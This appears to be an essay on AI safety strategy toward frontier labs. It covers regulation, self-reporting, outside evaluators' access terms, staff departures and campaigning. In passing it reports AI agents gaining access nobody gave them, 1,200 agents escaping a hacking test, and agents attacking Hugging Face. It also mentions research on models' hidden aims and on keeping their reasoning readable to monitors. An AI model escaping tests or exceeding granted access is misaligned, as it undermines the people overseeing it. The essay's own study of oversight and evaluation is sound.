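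In game theory, this strategy is called tit for tat, which means cooperating until the other side cheats, then retaliating, and forgiving if it reforms. A simplified version without forgiveness shows how often the regulator must catch cheating for the strategy to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm gains 3 a year by complying, 5 a year while it cheats undetected, and 1 a year once the regulator catches it and punishes it permanently. If the firm values each year 90% as much as the one before, complying is the better choice as long as the regulator has at least a one-in-nine chance of catching cheating in any given year. If the firm values each year only 60% as much, that chance must be at least two in three.

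Neither condition is easy to meet with AI labs. Regulators can't catch cheating if they can't check whether a lab is complying, and a lab that expects to build superhuman AI within a few years may care little about its relations with a regulator after that. Escalation also works only if the first offence is survivable, so a regulator would have to escalate in response to smaller warning signs, such as AI agents gaining access nobody gave them.

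### Polluters that promised to police themselves

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested part of this idea in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). Since the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency has let firms avoid the whole punitive part of a fine if they find their own violation through regular audits, report it promptly and correct it, usually within 60 days. Firms that find the violation in some other way, but still report and correct it, can avoid 75% of the punitive part. Both groups also commit to preventing further violations.

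Short and Toffel wanted to know which firms kept that commitment. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, and looked at the compliance of facilities that had promised to police themselves. They found that:

- Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely.
- They were also more likely to do so if they had made the promise without an explicit threat from the regulator.
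- Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

Heavy surveillance and explicit threats had opposite effects. A plausible explanation is that regular inspections reassure well-meaning managers that competitors aren't cheating, whereas threats lead other managers to make promises they never meant to keep. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can make use of a firm's good intentions but can't replace enforcement.

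These results mostly agree with Ayres and Braithwaite, and suggest that the cases in the left-hand column of the table need some enforcement too. The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide, since facilities chose whether to make the promise. It also comes entirely from behaviour that inspectors could check, so it is of little use for judging the cases in the bottom row.

### The case for keeping the alliance

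Scott Alexander defended cooperation with AI labs in a 2022 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He compared AI safety to an imagined world in which oil companies and environmentalists belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. People who feared extinction had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had invested in them. He asked whether they should turn against the companies.

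Alexander thought the argument for opposing AI labs was "pretty slim." Shaming AI companies would mostly hurt the three that took safety seriously, because they were the ones that would respond to it. Companies that cared less, such as Facebook, could then overtake them. The labs also funded good safety teams and gave them the latest models. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work, and a campaign against their field might make them as hostile as Texas oilmen are to environmentalists. Friendly labs might also agree to stopgap measures or help to draft regulation. A strict American law could keep less careful companies from overtaking the others by slowing every company at once, but it would not slow China, which Alexander considered the biggest difficulty.

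Opposing a faster race no longer means opposing AI researchers as a group. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that 394 OpenAI employees signed the July 2026 petition asking the government to help slow development. The heads of the leading labs have also called for a slower pace, so campaigning for a law to that effect hardly betrays them, since it holds them to their word.

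The labs have shown less restraint than Alexander hoped, and have retreated from promises to pause. But he was probably right about how the companies rank on safety, since Meta, formerly Facebook, still gets worse safety grades than the three labs he named. China also remains an argument against acting alone. His objection to pressure that falls only on the most careful labs has therefore held up best, and it is a reason to prefer laws that cover everyone.

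### What a regulator can do

A regulator can combine the two approaches more easily than anyone else, because it can both offer leniency and impose penalties. It could reduce the fine for a lab that promptly reports its own incidents, as environmental regulators do for firms. In a 2011 follow-up, Toffel and Short found that environmental regulators shifted their inspections away from facilities that had reported themselves, and that these facilities did improve. But their earlier study had found that close surveillance helps firms keep their promises to regulate themselves. An agency that oversees thousands of factories has to inspect some less in order to inspect others more, but a regulator with fewer than a dozen frontier labs could reduce a lab's fine for reporting itself and still inspect it just as often.

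Britain's AI Security Institute depends on labs letting it test their models. When the government founded the institute in 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading labs still had not given it access to their models before release. The government later said it planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. If the institute could punish labs for what it found, it might no longer have to ask for access, but labs might stop volunteering anything else.

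Aviation offers a precedent for separating the job of collecting safety reports from the job of punishing violations. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration asked pilots to report their mistakes and near misses. Many pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names and can't punish anyone. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

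This arrangement would be harder to copy for AI. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides who made it because there are so many pilots. There are so few frontier labs that anyone who read that 1,200 agents had escaped from a hacking test would soon work out which lab they belonged to. Experts are also scarce, and a separate regulator would have to compete with the institute for them.

Britain could divide the work according to what outsiders can check. The law would give AISI a right to test models for dangerous abilities, including models that labs use only internally, and a separate regulator would receive the results and decide on penalties. AISI's joint research with the labs on subjects such as models' hidden aims would stay voluntary, and what a lab disclosed there could not be used to fine it, with an exception for immediate dangers, which AISI would have to report. Lawyers would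 argue about where research ends and testing begins. Even so, this seems better than leaving all access to the labs' goodwill or letting anything they tell AISI be used as evidence against them.

### Evaluators who need the lab's permission

Private evaluators have no legal right to enter a lab, so they must bargain for access. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like" access to OpenAI, shortly after Anthropic made a similar promise. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information and was not seeking to approve whole reports.

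The table compares three of the agreements that followed.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anthropic can't veto findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
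| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information, and must confirm anything learned only from its employees |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected safety tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and no results on internal-only models may be published |

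NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports METR's terms and adds that newer evaluators at Anthropic get less access and need approval to publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. The unredacted findings do go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

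Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher who pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an unapproved employee contacts an Apollo evaluator, the evaluator must involve OpenAI before the two have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

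The public may learn little even when a lab gives outside evaluators generous access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the removal, so readers know that the evidence exists and that they have to rely on METR's interpretation of it.

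Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" labs is premature because nobody has a settled way to measure the risk of losing control. A financial auditor can report just a verdict because accountants agree on the method, but when the method is in dispute, other researchers need to see the evidence.

The evaluators can't easily demand better terms, because a lab that finds one group too troublesome can invite another. They can refuse and say why, or accept and describe the restrictions, as Apollo and Transluce have done. They have reason to accept weak terms if they learn something outsiders could not, provided nobody mistakes the result for a certificate of safety. A legal right of access would help them more than tact would. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed something similar for other industries. They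 wanted public interest groups to see whatever the regulator sees, join its negotiations with firms, and have the same power to sue, so that a regulator friendly to a firm could not quietly let it off.

Cooperation also depends on particular people inside the lab. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say they acted within the rules as they understood them, and that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside experts. OpenAI denies punishing them for their views and says they mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders can't judge who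 is right. But even if OpenAI was justified, employees who don't know what they are allowed to share will probably say less to an evaluator, which no access agreement can make up for.

### Employees who join, stay or leave

Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how its AI model, Claude, should behave, even though he thinks most of the danger comes from AIs that disobey their instructions. He said that unclear cases between obedience and disobedience also carry some danger, that the work suited his skills, and that he wanted to see how a lab deals with problems he had only written about.

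Carlsmith took the objections to working at Anthropic seriously. He thought the company might make the race worse, but guessed that the world was better off with it than without it, and believed that a person could do good even at a company that did harm overall. Some people think safety advocates should concentrate on restraining labs from outside. Carlsmith agreed that restraint is extremely important, but argued that labs can support it too, for example by publishing evidence of danger. He admitted that having so many safety researchers at one company was a real problem and that he was adding to it. To protect his independence, he negotiated the right to write about AI without the company's approval, except about his own work there, and planned his finances so he could afford to leave.

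Carlsmith puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He believes that no private company should be able to impose such a risk and that a wiser world would not let Anthropic or its rivals build superintelligence yet. He therefore did not take a job at Anthropic out of opposition to regulation. He thought the company might one day have to drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident that it would do so if necessary.

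Others see less reason for trust. In late 2025 Mikhail Samin argued in *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy* that the company's leaders had given people the impression that they would not push the frontier of AI forward, and had then done it anyway. He also argued that they had worked against regulation people might have expected them to support. In his view, nothing in the company's structure would make them keep their promises. Some people who think Anthropic was right to build frontier models still accept that its leaders either misled people about this or badly misjudged what they would do.

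Anthropic has since become a public company. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a trust whose members may not directly hold company stock elects most of the board, and that the founders control just over half the votes on almost everything else. This protects the leaders from investors who want faster profits, but it does little to address Samin's worry about the leaders themselves.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had researched model training for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he claimed that their safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, not that it was fake. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes two senior safety researchers at Anthropic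 who agreed with him about the danger. One of them, Evan Hubinger, stayed at the company even though he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

Coxon, Hubinger and Carlsmith thus disagree less about the danger than about how much one person can change by working at a lab. That may depend on the person's job. Coxon's work made models more capable, so his departure slowed that work slightly. When a safety researcher leaves, the lab becomes slightly less safe, though the researcher may do more good elsewhere. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) explains one such move. Joe Benton thought that competition made every frontier company underinvest in safety, so he went to METR to evaluate the companies from outside.

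A month after Coxon's resignation, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, wrote an open letter to people still working at the labs, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He conceded that they have information and resources that outsiders lack, but argued that their work was not slowing the race enough. He recalled ignoring warnings himself for years because he loved his research. He invited them to join organisations such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, to which Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million. The letter is therefore partly a recruitment appeal, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

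This advice carries a danger that the economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, the people who care most about quality often leave first, and they are also the ones who would have complained most effectively. If Bengio persuades only safety researchers, the labs will keep the staff who worry least. But Hirschman also thought that complaints carry more weight when the people making them could leave, so an employee who is ready to resign can get more out of a lab than one who has decided never to go. Rather than ask his former colleagues to leave, Coxon suggested that they use the moment to "call for different conditions," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

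It seems reasonable for a safety researcher to stay at a lab while the work needs inside access and the lab acts on the results, and to decide in advance what would be a reason to leave. Otherwise, it is easy to keep finding reasons to stay. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among people who had accepted that the race would happen anyway.

### What campaigners can win

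Campaigners have no access to lose and cannot fine anyone. Rob Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that public pressure has still achieved a lot for modest effort. Many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and the companies are afraid that their staff will decide they work for the bad guys. He also thinks events may move too fast for legislation, so the threat of public outrage has to be ready.

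One of Wiblin's examples is the draft federal law that Anthropic circulated in private. Under the draft, the government could stop a training run only if the commerce secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to a single federal court in Washington. The secretary would have to show an imminent risk and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. An order would expire after 45 days unless the secretary proved the case again. The draft would also have overridden much state legislation on frontier AI. After heavy criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite that part, although Wiblin says the changes it had described by early November would not let states halt a model. He could understand why Anthropic didn't want to give wide discretion to an administration that had been hostile to it, but he thought it would be better to leave some of the power with the states.

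Altman's promise of employee-like access is a less encouraging example. He made it four days after Coxon's resignation, when the labs were under intense public scrutiny, and by November OpenAI was offering much less. One broken promise is weak evidence, but it fits Short and Toffel's finding that firms are less likely to keep commitments they make under an explicit threat. Campaigners who win a promise should try to get it into law or a contract while people are still paying attention.

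Pressure also works best for demands that outsiders can check. Anyone can compare the terms in Transluce's announcement with what Altman promised. If campaigners demanded that a lab "take alignment seriously," the lab could publish a few blog posts and nobody could tell whether it had complied.

### Doing both at once

One person can rarely both cooperate with a lab and oppose it. An evaluator who leads protests outside a lab probably won't be invited back. A movement can divide the work, as environmentalists did over McDonald's foam burger boxes. Community groups began campaigning against the boxes in the late 1980s. In August 1990 the Environmental Defense Fund, which took no money from McDonald's, agreed to study the company's waste with it. That November McDonald's announced that it would give up the boxes, a change that was very easy to check. The protests gave the company a reason to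 change and the Fund helped it work out how, though nobody can say how much each contributed.

Some experimental evidence also supports this. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments in which 2,772 participants read about animal rights or climate groups. Participants supported a moderate group more if the movement also had a faction with radical tactics, apparently because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Those tactics included property destruction and violence, and Alexander rightly warned that these would lose AI safety its support. The experiments also measured public opinion, and a lab deciding whom to let into its offices may react differently.

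The larger difficulty for AI safety is that the parts of the movement are so closely connected. Balesni helped found Apollo before working at OpenAI, which Apollo now evaluates, and Benton went from Anthropic to METR. These connections make cooperation easier because people already trust one another. But they can also make an independent evaluator look like a friend of the lab, or a safety researcher inside a lab look like an agent of its critics.

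Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, described a related problem in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking," meaning that much of what it does would increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, prefers to hire people who share its concerns, and tries to keep some information secret. Outsiders can't see people's motives, so they resist, as they would with anyone else gathering power. Ngo recommended more work that outsiders would regard as legitimate, such as informing the public and designing ways to stop AI from concentrating power. He also thought decision-makers' competence mattered more than whether they were already worried about AI, because the danger would become more obvious with time.

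One reply is that every group that wants to change policy seeks influence, and that the labs are gathering far more power than their critics. This is fair but doesn't remove the suspicion. Another reply is that waiting for competent people to notice the danger is risky if the clearest evidence comes too late. Events since 2024 partly support Ngo on this point, because the Hugging Face attack alarmed many people outside the safety community.

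Ngo's advice is easier to follow for some kinds of opposition than for others. Campaigners gain little power by pushing for public incident reports or a legal right of access for any qualified evaluator. They would gain far more if their friends were put in charge of deciding which labs may train models, and even a lab that shared their fears would have a reason to resist that. The organisations could reduce suspicion by disclosing who funds them and where their staff used to work, and by making people wait before they evaluate a former employer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. If a regulator set such rules, they would protect the evaluators' independence as well as the lab's secrets.
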